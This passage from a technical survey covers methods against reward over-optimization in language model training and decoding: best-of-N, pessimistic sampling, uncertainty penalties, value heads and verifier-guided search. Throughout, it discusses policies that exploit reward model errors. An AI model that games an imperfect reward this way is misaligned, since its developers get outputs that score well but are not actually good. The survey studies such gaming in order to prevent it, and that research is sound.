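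The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the best policy and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which turns differences in reward into probabilities of preference. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of rewards. This factor is 7.4 for R = 1 but about 485 million for R = 10, which would make the bound useless for realistic amounts of data. The best β depends on how well the data cover the good policy, which the developer doesn't know.

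### Best-of-N and inference-time pessimism

Best-of-N sampling maximizes a score without training the reference model. The reference model writes N responses, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The only protection against the reward model's errors is to keep N small. Suppose one response in a thousand is overrated enough to outscore all the others. Best-of-10 returns an overrated response about 1 percent of the time, best-of-100 about 10 percent and best-of-1,000 about 63 percent.

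Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

C/N + √N · ε

where C again belongs to the comparison policy and ε is the reward model's error on the reference model's responses. More candidates make it likelier that a good response is among them, which reduces the first term, but also make it likelier that an overrated one is, which increases the second. Even the best choice of N gives a bound proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N really does this badly.

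Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the amount of computation from the strength of the constraint. It aims to sample from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, which is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max( 0, (r(y) − λ) / β )

where r(y) is the reward model's score and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's weight grows in proportion to its score, whereas under KL it would grow exponentially. The algorithm has four steps:

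1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the average weight of these responses is 1.
3. Go through N further responses, and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could earn.
4. Return the first accepted response. If the program accepts none, return one more draw from the reference model.

For example, suppose every response has a true reward of 0.5, but the reward model gives one in a thousand a score of 1. With β = 0.05, λ is about 0.45, so an ordinary response has a weight of 0.99 and an overrated one a weight of 11. The program accepts every overrated response it draws but only 9 percent of ordinary ones, so it stops after about eleven draws on average. It returns an overrated response 1.1 percent of the time, and allowing more draws does not change this rate. The number of candidates it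 needs grows roughly with 1/β, whereas rejection sampling from the KL-constrained policy would need a number that grows with exp(1/β).

The guarantee depends on coverage, the probability the reference model gives to good responses. No algorithm that only samples and scores responses can guarantee a shortfall much below √C · ε, and Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, their algorithm matches this limit up to a constant. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the comparison policy always gives a correct answer. If the reference model is correct once in 100 times, C is 100 and the limit is about 0.1. If it is correct once in 10,000 times, C is 10,000 and the limit is about 1, which guarantees nothing for rewards between 0 and 1.

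Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β and a large enough N, their algorithm keeps quality above a floor that doesn't depend on N. Best-of-N has no such floor. They call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", but they acknowledge that quality can still fall toward the floor if it starts above it.

The experiments used about 20,000 responses per question and compared the two methods with a budget of 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the reference model, Mistral-7B.

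| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (smallest) | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| Gemma-RM | +25.4 | +22.5 |
| Llama-RM | +57.3 | +58.3 |
| ArmoRM (largest) | +53.2 | +63.7 |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model and hurt with the strongest. Huang and colleagues examined one question closely, using responses from another model, and found that ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so more candidates could only help. The pattern was similar for the smaller Phi-3-Mini model. On the harder MATH and MMLU tests, the standard errors were often larger than the differences.

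The comparison is biased towards pessimism because it uses the best β for each combination of models and task but leaves best-of-N at its largest budget. When Huang and colleagues also tuned N, the two methods performed similarly. They had a theoretical reason to expect this, since best-of-N is nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong. Pessimism still has the advantage that, with OASST, its accuracy kept rising with more candidates when β was well chosen, whereas the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell. At smaller values of β, the accuracy of pessimism still declined somewhat, partly because the program used best-of-N whenever it accepted no response.

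In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) object that a fixed pessimistic rule underuses good candidates. If high scores are rare, weights that grow only linearly with the score leave most of the probability on mediocre responses. Their method estimates how many candidates for each prompt score near the maximum. It uses a penalty closer to KL when few do and closer to chi-squared when many do. They report better results than fixed rules for a range of reference and reward models. But the estimate uses only the reward model's scores, which don't show whether a rare high score belongs to an outstanding response or an overrated one.

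### From whole responses to prefixes

All these guarantees concern rewards for complete responses. A token-level decoder would first need values that match the policy it is trying to reproduce. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) derives these values for the KL penalty. If the whole-response policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the decoder should multiply each token's reference probability by the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's completions after that token. A value head trained on average reward estimates the average of r(y) instead.

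The difference can be large. Suppose that every completion of one prefix earns 0.5, while half the completions of another earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Both prefixes have an average reward of 0.5. At β = 0.05, converting the average of exp(r/β) back into reward units gives 0.5 for the first prefix and 0.97 for the second. The second value is higher because a policy steered this way would go on to generate the completions that earn 1.

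The same scheme works for the chi-squared policy, because Rohatgi and colleagues allow any non-negative weight on finished texts. A value head would have to predict the average of max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β) over completions, with λ estimated once for each prompt. If no response scored below λ, this average would be (V − λ)/β, so the ordinary prefix value V would be enough.

A developer could instead apply a chi-squared penalty separately at each token. The decoder already has a Q-value and a reference probability for every token in the vocabulary, so it could compute λ exactly, without rejection sampling. But the penalty constrains the whole response less tightly than it constrains each token, because the coefficient C multiplies over tokens, whereas KL divergences add. If each of 100 tokens independently has a C of 1.1, the response has a C of about 14,000, and the bound on its error is 117 times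 ε. Rohatgi and colleagues make a related point about coverage, that a policy that never more than doubles the probability of any token can still make some complete response 2^H times as likely, where H is its length in tokens.

Small errors in prefix values also accumulate during decoding. In one of their examples, texts consist of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, the reference model chooses among them at random, and any text without a *c* is correct. The value head is exact except that it overestimates the value of prefixes ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + δ. With δ = 0.1, the decoder picks *a* 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. This is hard to notice in a text of 100 letters. In a text of 10,000 letters, the decoder produces about 5,238 *a*'s where the correct policy would produce 5,000, give or take 50, so the two policies' distributions over texts barely overlap.

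In another example, the value head is correct but one token late, so it gives every candidate for the next token the same value. The decoder then samples from the reference model as if it had no value head. But after each token, the estimate shows whether the previous choice was good. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in an algorithm that sometimes deletes its last token and tries again. It moves back and forth along the tree of possible texts, with probabilities set by the reference model and the value head. In the long run, it produces complete texts with the right relative probabilities even if the values of the prefixes are imperfect. In their experiments, it outperformed simpler samplers on tasks such as writing balanced brackets and Python test cases.

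Backtracking corrects errors in the values of unfinished texts, provided that the scores of finished texts are right. If the reward model overrates a finished text, the algorithm will produce that text too often. Using chi-squared weights for finished texts would limit this excess, since no response could then be more than about 1 + 1/β times as likely as under the reference model.

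## Making the penalty grow with uncertainty

A KL or chi-squared penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference model, so a move of a given size gets the same penalty whether the value behind it rests on thousands of examples or is a guess. If a developer can estimate how uncertain each value is, for example from the disagreement between value heads, the penalty can be small where the values are well supported and large where they are not. One design subtracts the uncertainty from the value of each option. Another leaves the values unchanged and raises the KL coefficient β where they are uncertain.

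### Lowering a value or raising the KL coefficient

For a decoder with a KL penalty, subtracting the uncertainty gives

π(a | h) ∝ π_ref(a | h) · exp( (Q(h, a) − k · u(h, a)) / β )

where u(h, a) is the uncertainty of the token's value and k sets the size of the deduction. Raising the KL coefficient gives

π(a | h) ∝ π_ref(a | h) · exp( Q(h, a) / β(h) )

where β(h) is higher after prefixes with uncertain values. All tokens after a prefix share the same β(h), so raising it divides all their advantages by the same factor. It cannot single out one bad token.

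Suppose the reference model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The value head correctly estimates A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. Its estimate of 0.9 for C is a guess, and the true value is 0.3. The table shows how often the decoder picks each token and the average true value of its choices.

| Rule | A | B | C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.51 |
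| β = 0.1 | 9% | 12% | 79% | 0.35 |
| β = 0.4 | 48% | 31% | 22% | 0.49 |
| β = 0.1, with 0.5 subtracted from C | 41% | 56% | 3% | 0.55 |

Raising β to 0.4 prevents most of the harm from C, but the decoder then barely uses the correct estimate for B. An even larger β would only bring the result back to the reference model's 0.51. Subtracting 0.5 from C's estimate alone does better than the reference model.

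Raising β works better than a deduction when all the tokens after a prefix are equally uncertain, because an equal deduction from every value has no effect on the decoder, while a higher β still weakens the response to noise. Suppose the true advantages after a prefix are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the value head adds independent Gaussian errors of the same size. The best estimate of a token's true advantage is then half the value head's estimate, and halving every advantage is the same as doubling β. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the best estimate is a fifth of the value head's, so β should be five times its original value. A developer could combine the two, using β(h) for the uncertainty that all tokens share and the deduction for tokens that are more uncertain than the rest.

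### A formula for the size of the deduction

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a deduction from the KL coefficient. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They replace the reward model's single score with a probability distribution p over the possible rewards r of a response. They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution q to make the average reward as low as possible, but who pays β for each nat by which q diverges from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

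min over q of ( average of r under q + β · KL(q, p) )

The solution resembles the derivation of the KL-constrained policy. Define

q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(−r/β) under p. Taking logarithms gives r = −β · log( q*(r) / p(r) ) − β · log Z. Substituting this for r turns the adversary's total into β · KL(q, q*) − β · log Z. The divergence is zero when q equals q*, so the effective reward is

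−β · log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

where E is the average under p. If p is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, then E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−m/β + s²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is

m − s² / (2β)

With β = 0.5, the deduction equals the variance. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 falls to 1.0, while one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 falls only to 1.46, so the second response now ranks higher. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, the policy makes the first 2.7 times as likely as the second without the deduction. With the deduction, it makes the second 2.5 times as likely as the first. The ranking flips only when β is below 0.96, because a larger β makes the adversary weaker.

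The formula also connects the rules for combining an ensemble's scores. As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the ensemble's lowest score. The Gaussian version is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used, with the multiplier fixed at 1/(2β) instead of tuned. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy and the adversary, but they acknowledge that the two values could differ. Their argument is theoretical, so it does not show that the fixed multiplier works better than a tuned one.

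The Gaussian version can be far too pessimistic when β is small. Suppose eight members of an ensemble score a response 2 and two score it 0, for a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.64. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, but the Gaussian version gives −1.6, which is below every member's score. For token values between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 at a guidance strength of 20 (β = 0.05) leads to a deduction of 2.5, more than the full range of the values. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. With five members, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71 percent.

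The penalty is very small when the model is confident in its estimate, even if the estimate is wrong. If a response has a true reward of 0.5 but the model estimates a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its effective reward at β = 0.5 is 1.99, above both responses in the earlier example. The adversary can only shift probability between rewards to which p assigns nonzero probability. If p puts all its probability on 2, the effective reward is 2 for any β.

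Errors that ensemble members share cause a milder version of this problem. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, a deduction based on the variance between members would be only a fifth as large as the formula requires. Hahami and colleagues also point out that the usual training data make confidence hard to learn, because a pair of responses gets the same label whether 51 percent or 99 percent of people prefer the winner. They suggest training on graded preferences instead.

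### Measuring uncertainty with LoRA ensembles and a learned spread

Most experiments with uncertainty penalties on language models score whole responses. In an early example, *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained five LoRA additions to one frozen language model as an ensemble of reward models. An extra training term makes the members less similar by pushing their weight matrices to be linearly independent. PPO then maximizes the mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation between members, with a separate KL penalty.

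The disagreement was more useful with the extra term because it grew gradually throughout training. Without the term, disagreement rose quickly as the policy began to move away from the starting model, which made it hard to tell good responses from over-optimized ones later on.

Zhai and colleagues tested the penalty on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger gold reward model to measure quality. Training on the mean score of the diverse ensemble still led to significant over-optimization, but subtracting the standard deviation from the mean eliminated it in runs with four random seeds. This comparison isolates the penalty's effect better than their comparison with ordinary training, where the kind of reward model also differed. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may be too conservative about good responses that are only slightly unusual.

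Even the diverse ensemble's confidence was poorly calibrated. With Llama-2-7B, the ensemble predicted people's preferences correctly 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for a single fully fine-tuned model. But the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell only from 0.515 to 0.485. This error is calculated from the ensemble's mean score, so it doesn't directly test whether disagreement among the ensemble's members predicts errors.

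*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra computation of an ensemble. Its reward model, PURM, has one head for the mean reward of a response and another for the standard deviation. It learns both from ordinary preference pairs by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the two responses' reward distributions. Suppose the model wrongly scores the rejected response 2 points higher. If the standard deviation of the difference is zero, the predicted probability of the human's choice is 12 percent. A standard deviation of 3 raises it to about 28 percent, which lowers the training loss. Training therefore increases the standard deviation where the model ranks pairs wrongly and reduces it where the ranking is right.

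PURM measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. It subtracts a multiple of the average overlap from the reward, instead of subtracting this standard deviation directly. Sun and colleagues argue that a given standard deviation matters less when the means are far apart, because the model is then unlikely to confuse good responses with bad ones. In their experiments, subtracting the overlap worked better than subtracting the standard deviation.

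They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on each reward model and had GPT-4o-mini compare Qwen's answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows the highest win rate in each run and when it occurred.

| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Lowest score of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
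| PURM with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The penalty delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. A developer without a reliable judge could not know when to stop training. Sun and colleagues used a multiplier of 10, while a multiplier of 50 prevented the policy from learning a stable strategy.

Measuring uncertainty by overlap can make the penalty smaller for an overrated response than for an ordinary one. Suppose recent responses all have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same distribution overlaps with them completely and loses 10 points. A response with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of only 0.14, so it loses 1.4 points. If the model has overrated this response, the penalty increases its lead over an ordinary response from 4 points to about 12.6. Raising the overrated response's standard deviation to 3 would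 increase its penalty to 5.2 points, still about half the ordinary response's. Real responses have more varied means, which makes the effect smaller, but a confident and extreme score still receives little penalty.

Sun and colleagues also tested PURM's uncertainty without training a policy. As they reversed more of the preference labels, the uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell. It should fall, because the labels become consistent again when nearly all of them are reversed. The uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. But Sun and colleagues measured it by the overlap between the score distributions of responses from the same dataset, so part of this increase could come from PURM giving similar mean scores to all the responses in an unfamiliar dataset.

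### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

A developer can also measure how unfamiliar a response is, without asking whether several models agree on its score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-N sampling. The name comes from curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which reward a system for reaching situations that a predictor network finds hard to predict. Their method, caution, penalizes such responses instead, in four steps:

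1. The language model writes answers to a set of training questions, which serve as examples of typical responses.
2. A small predictor network learns to reproduce the features that a hidden layer of the frozen reward model computes for these answers.
3. At selection time, the program measures the predictor's squared error on each candidate. The error should be small for typical responses and large for unusual ones.
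4. The program puts the errors and the reward scores on a common scale, subtracts a multiple of the error from the score, and returns the candidate with the highest result.

Training the predictor requires questions but no correct answers or human ratings. Because the penalty doesn't depend on disagreement among the members of an ensemble, it can also lower the score of a strange response that all of them would overrate.

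Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the small OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions, so the other two tests also measure how well the penalty transfers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best number of candidates and for 512, the largest number tried.

| Test | Reward model alone | Both | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
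| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combination did best, and its accuracy fell only 1.5 points by 512 candidates, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising steadily with more candidates. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked better than the combination. The penalty was evidently useful there, but mostly because the reward model's scores were poor. The results don't show that the penalty can identify which high scores are wrong.

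In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000 candidates. The penalty moved it to 996th place, probably because it lacked the required final line. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. Some of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from selecting answers in the right format.

The best accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.0 percent when the predictor learned to reproduce the reward model's features, compared with 74.9 percent when it learned to reproduce those of a randomly initialized network. Larger predictors had half the training error but chose slightly worse answers, because they also learned to reproduce the features of unusual responses.

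Yu and colleagues see caution as less conservative than InferenceTimePessimism, which Block also helped to develop. InferenceTimePessimism limits how much more likely any response can become, whether or not its score is accurate, while caution can leave a rare response unpenalized if its features look familiar. Yu and colleagues did not test the two methods on the same models, but they prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear rewards.

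Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar idea to PPO. They train a reward model with a compressed internal representation that should keep only what predicts people's preferences. The penalty is the Mahalanobis distance, in this representation, between a new response and the fine-tuned model's responses. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the fine-tuned model's responses vary little. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 from their mean gives a distance of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were usually far from the fine-tuned model's responses.

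With GPT-4 as judge, Llama-2-7B trained with the distance penalty won 28.2 percent of helpfulness comparisons and lost 24.2 percent against a version trained on the same reward model without it. On harmlessness, it won 39.2 percent and lost 16.3 percent. Against a version trained on the same reward model with a KL penalty, it won 57.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons and lost 13.0 percent. Miao and colleagues argue that a KL penalty restricts the policy too much because it limits the probability of each token, even when an unusual wording has an ordinary meaning. Their distance penalty allows any wording whose representation stays close to those of ordinary responses.

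Unfamiliarity is still only a substitute for uncertainty about the reward. The overrated compliment from the earlier example is common in ordinary responses, so neither caution nor the distance penalty would lower its score much. Both could heavily penalize an original and correct solution.

### The conflict over which tokens to constrain

LoRA ensembles, PURM, caution and the distance penalty all adjust the score of a finished response. Two other methods change the KL penalty token by token, but they differ in where they make it strict.

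Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, relax the penalty where the reference model is uncertain about the next token. They multiply each token's KL term by a power of

J(h) = (H_max − H(h)) / H_max

where H(h) is the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities and H_max is the highest possible entropy. J is close to 1 when the model is nearly sure of the next token and 0 when it considers every token equally likely. Suppose that the vocabulary has 16 tokens and the model is split evenly between two. J is then 0.75, and with an exponent of 10 the penalty falls to about 6 percent of its full strength. This weight depends only on the prefix, so it affects all the tokens after that prefix equally.

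They tested this with an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model first learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then trained on eight-digit numbers with reinforcement learning. Most errors came from a few critical tokens, where the model tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. The relaxed KL penalty led to much better results than a standard one and kept the probability of the correct choice at these tokens high.

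Huang, Li and colleagues argue for the opposite in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026). Their method, AttentionPO, tightens the penalty on important tokens. It finds them by prompting the reference model to judge which of two responses is better and measuring how much attention each token receives as the model produces its judgment. The weights average 1 over a response, but the largest is typically about 30. Huang, Li and colleagues reason that these tokens influence the implied reward most, so a policy can raise that reward most by over-optimizing them.

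With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AttentionPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 49.0 percent under ordinary DPO to 60.8 percent. On Arena-Hard it did slightly worse than DPO, with 52.1 percent against 54.0. Neither benchmark measures over-optimization. AttentionPO's loss also multiplies each token's gradient by that token's weight, so important tokens receive larger updates. The gains could therefore come from concentrating learning on these tokens, and they are weak evidence that the stricter penalty prevents exploitation.

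The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because neither weight measures value uncertainty, which is how far the estimate Q(h, a) could be from the true value. The entropy in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* measures how widely the reference model spreads its probability over the next tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weight leaves out the model's uncertainty about its own predictions and does not address overconfidence. AttentionPO's weight measures how much a token matters to the verdict, which could be high even when the verdict is unreliable.

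In the addition task, the reference model was uncertain at the critical tokens, but exploring there was safe because the program could check every final answer exactly, which left no reward errors to exploit. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely surnames, the reference model is also uncertain, but the value head's values are mostly guesses because its fixed training dataset contains few of the names. Relaxing the KL penalty there would let the policy move further toward the most overrated surname. A reference model may also be nearly certain of the next word while the values of the alternatives are guesses, because the writers in the data never used them. A coefficient based on value uncertainty would be high in both of these cases, but low at the addition task's critical tokens once the checked answers had made their values reliable.

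### Moving from response scores to token values

A developer who steers a decoder token by token could still use the penalties on whole responses, most simply by subtracting the penalty from each finished response's reward and training the value head on the result. Tokens that often lead to responses with uncertain rewards then get lower values. If a token leads equally often to a response that scores 0.8 with no penalty and to one that scores 0.9 with a penalty of 0.6, its value falls from 0.85 to 0.55. This corrects for errors in the reward model, but the value head can still overestimate the penalized reward of a token it has never seen. Correcting that requires a second penalty, based on the value head's own uncertainty.

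This second deduction has to exclude differences between completions. In the earlier example, where half of a prefix's completions earn 1 and half earn 0, the KL-optimal value at β = 0.05 is 0.97. Treating the spread between completions as uncertainty in the effective-reward formula would instead give 0.03, even if the value head had learned the outcomes exactly. If a value head predicted a whole distribution of outcomes, as PURM does for rewards, subtracting its variance would also penalize this spread. Using the variation among several heads' estimates of the average outcome avoids this problem, because all the heads can estimate 0.5 even though individual completions differ.

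## The case for exploration and better value data instead of pessimism

All the penalties so far lower a value when it is uncertain, which makes sense if poorly supported values tend to be too high. A rival view is that, at least in reasoning tasks, the more harmful error is often to underestimate a value. When the value head underestimates a good prefix, the search discards it and no later step can bring it back. A pessimistic rule would lower the prefix's value further, so the search would discard it even sooner.

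Suppose several value heads score two half-finished solutions to a mathematics problem. One takes an unusual but correct approach and has a true value of 0.7, but the heads' estimates have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The other contains a common mistake and has a true value of 0.2, but its estimates have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Ranking by the mean puts the wrong solution ahead by 0.05. Subtracting one standard deviation widens its lead to 0.20, while adding one puts the correct solution ahead, 0.70 to 0.60. If the standard deviations were swapped, only subtracting would rank the correct solution first. The dispute is therefore partly over whether uncertain prefixes are more often better or worse than their mean estimates.

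### When guided search falls behind repeated sampling

The main evidence for the rival view comes from *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), which compares two ways of using a budget of samples. In repeated sampling, the model writes complete solutions independently. In verifier-guided search, the model writes several candidates for the next step, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the model continues only the highest-scoring ones. The verifier was either an outcome value model, which predicts whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer, or a process reward model (PRM), which judges the steps. The measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k finished solutions is correct.

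With one sample, search guided by a PRM scored more than 20 points higher than repeated sampling on GSM8K, though the search still compares several candidates at each step before it arrives at that one solution. With 32 samples, it scored about 5 points lower. On the harder MATH problems, it fell nearly 30 points behind. Yu, Li and Wang found the same pattern with two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and with both kinds of verifier.

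Repeated sampling gains from every extra attempt because the attempts are independent. A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Solutions from a guided search share their early steps, so if every surviving partial solution contains the same mistake after the second step, all 32 finished solutions will contain it too. A search that has a 98 percent chance of keeping at least one valid path at each step will still have one after eight steps only 85 percent of the time, so its pass@k cannot exceed 85 percent however many solutions it finishes.

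A larger budget doesn't necessarily make pruning safer. Suppose the model starts with the right idea 20 percent of the time and with a wrong idea otherwise, and the verifier scores the wrong idea slightly higher. If the search generates 128 first steps and keeps the 32 with the highest scores, about 102 of the 128 will be wrong, and the right idea will almost never be among those kept. Repeated sampling would start with the right idea in about six of 32 attempts.

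Yu, Li and Wang found that 77 to 89 percent of the failures of search with an outcome value model were selection failures, in which the search had valid partial solutions among its candidates but discarded them all. They also tried stochastic selection, which chooses survivors partly at random, so a good path with a low score is less likely to survive but still can.

These results show that verifiers rank paths wrongly, but not that they underestimate the valid ones, because a search also discards a valid path when enough invalid ones have inflated scores. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) explains the same pruning this way, arguing that as the reasoning gets deeper, noise in the PRM's scores leads the search to keep prefixes that cannot succeed in place of promising ones.

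Suppose the verifier correctly scores a valid path at 0.7. Its rivals each have a true value of 0.4, but their scores have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring path will discard the valid one 21 percent of the time with ten rivals and 90 percent of the time with a hundred. In this case, lowering the rivals' scores, as a pessimist recommends, would fix the problem, provided that the uncertainty estimate identifies which scores are inflated.

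### Keeping uncertain paths in the search

In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) use disagreement between a value model's components as a reason to keep a path. The model's last layer has ten components, and each component's output is the sum of a trainable part and a frozen random part, which they call a prior. Suppose the frozen parts of two components contribute 0.3 and −0.2 on a familiar prefix with a true value of 0.6. The trainable parts learn to contribute 0.3 and 0.8, so the components agree. On an unfamiliar prefix, the trainable parts have not learned to compensate for the frozen parts, so the components disagree.

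This takes little extra compute and helps keep value heads on a shared backbone from becoming too similar, as they tend to do. It can't help if the backbone represents an unfamiliar prefix much like a familiar one, because the trainable parts will then cancel the frozen parts on the unfamiliar prefix too, and the components will agree.

The search uses Group Thompson Sampling to choose which candidates to keep. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which balances exploration against reward, draws one random value from each option's estimated distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. The search can repeat this with fresh draws to fill several places. Suppose the unusual correct solution from the earlier example competes for four places with eight solutions that all contain the common mistake. Ranking by the mean never keeps the correct solution, but Thompson sampling with independent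 Gaussian draws keeps it about three times in four, because the solution's wide distribution often produces the highest draw.

On GSM8K with Mistral 7B and 16 samples, this method reached a pass@k of 90.5 percent, compared with 85.8 percent for ordinary guided search. Repeated sampling without a value model reached 90.8 percent, a lead of about four of the 1,319 test problems. At this budget, the new method recovered nearly all of the pass@k lost by guided search, but using a value model still gave no gain over independent attempts.

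With one sample, the method solved 67.8 percent of problems, while ordinary guided search solved 75.4 percent. When the method can keep only one candidate, choosing one with a lower mean value puts its only answer at risk. In this first version of the paper, from February 2025, using uncertainty also helped little on MATH.

Yu, Li and Wang also tested the simplest optimistic rule, which ranks candidates by their mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It did worse than ignoring uncertainty. If uncertain paths were usually better than they looked, the rule should have helped. One possible reason it didn't is that the value model's uncertainty is also high for nonsense, so a fixed bonus can fill all the places with strange candidates. Random draws spread the places among candidates with different strengths. The results therefore support keeping a varied set of paths more than they support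 optimism about uncertain ones.

Other methods use uncertainty to decide where to search more. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty by running the PRM several times with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). A controller trained by reinforcement learning then distributes the available computation. They prove that the regret of standard search, its accumulated shortfall against the best choices, grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the regret of an uncertainty-aware strategy can grow more slowly, so that its average shortfall per decision shrinks. In their experiments, the method reduced the effect of PRM errors on unfamiliar reasoning.

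*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports a negative result for uncertainty-aware tree search. In this method, a separate model predicts the PRM's uncertainty, and the search tries more continuations where that uncertainty is high. With instruction-tuned language models, the method only matched ordinary beam search. With models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, it did worse than beam search, and the gap widened as the search budget grew. The uncertainty model had been accurate on held-out data similar to its training data. But a larger search reaches more prefixes unlike those data, where the uncertainty estimates seem to fail along with the PRM's scores. Pessimism would have the same problem, because a penalty based on these estimates would be wrong at the same prefixes.

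### Training values on what the guided policy writes

A developer who can generate and score new text does not have to choose how to treat an uncertain value, because more data can make it less uncertain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, do this with a method they call Iterative Value Refinement (IVR). They argue that value models are inaccurate mainly because developers train them only on text from the unsteered reference model, whereas guided decoding leads to prefixes that this model rarely writes. The method has three steps:

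1. The reference model writes four responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A value model learns by regression to predict the final score from every prefix.
3. The value model guides the decoder (with w = 2 in the experiments) as it writes new responses, and training returns to the second step.

Training on guided text can raise values that were too low. Suppose the reference model correctly finishes a promising but difficult half-solution 20 percent of the time, while the guided policy does so 60 percent of the time. A value model trained only on the reference model's text learns 0.2, which is correct for the reference model but far too low for the guided policy. After another round of training, this time on the guided policy's text, the value model can learn 0.6.

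Training on the guided policy's responses also corrects overestimates, by the same process that corrects them in ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, if the reference model writes a token once in a thousand times, it will write that token about 4 times in 4,000 responses that reach similar prefixes. If the value head overrates the token by 0.42, the guided policy will write it about 250 times at a guidance strength of 10, which gives the next round of training plenty of evidence that the token's value is lower than predicted.

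Underestimated tokens get no such correction if the guided policy stops writing them. If the value head underestimates a token by 0.42 and the reference model writes it 10 percent of the time, guidance at the same strength cuts its appearances from about 400 to about 7. The first round of training would have contained enough examples to estimate this token's value well, but a token that was rare from the start may never appear often enough for that. Sampling several responses per prompt and using milder guidance during data collection both help.

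The table shows the average reward under beam search that keeps the highest-value blocks of text. FUDGE and VAS are earlier methods that train only on the reference model's text. FUDGE uses regression on outcomes, and VAS uses partly bootstrapped targets.

| Value model | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
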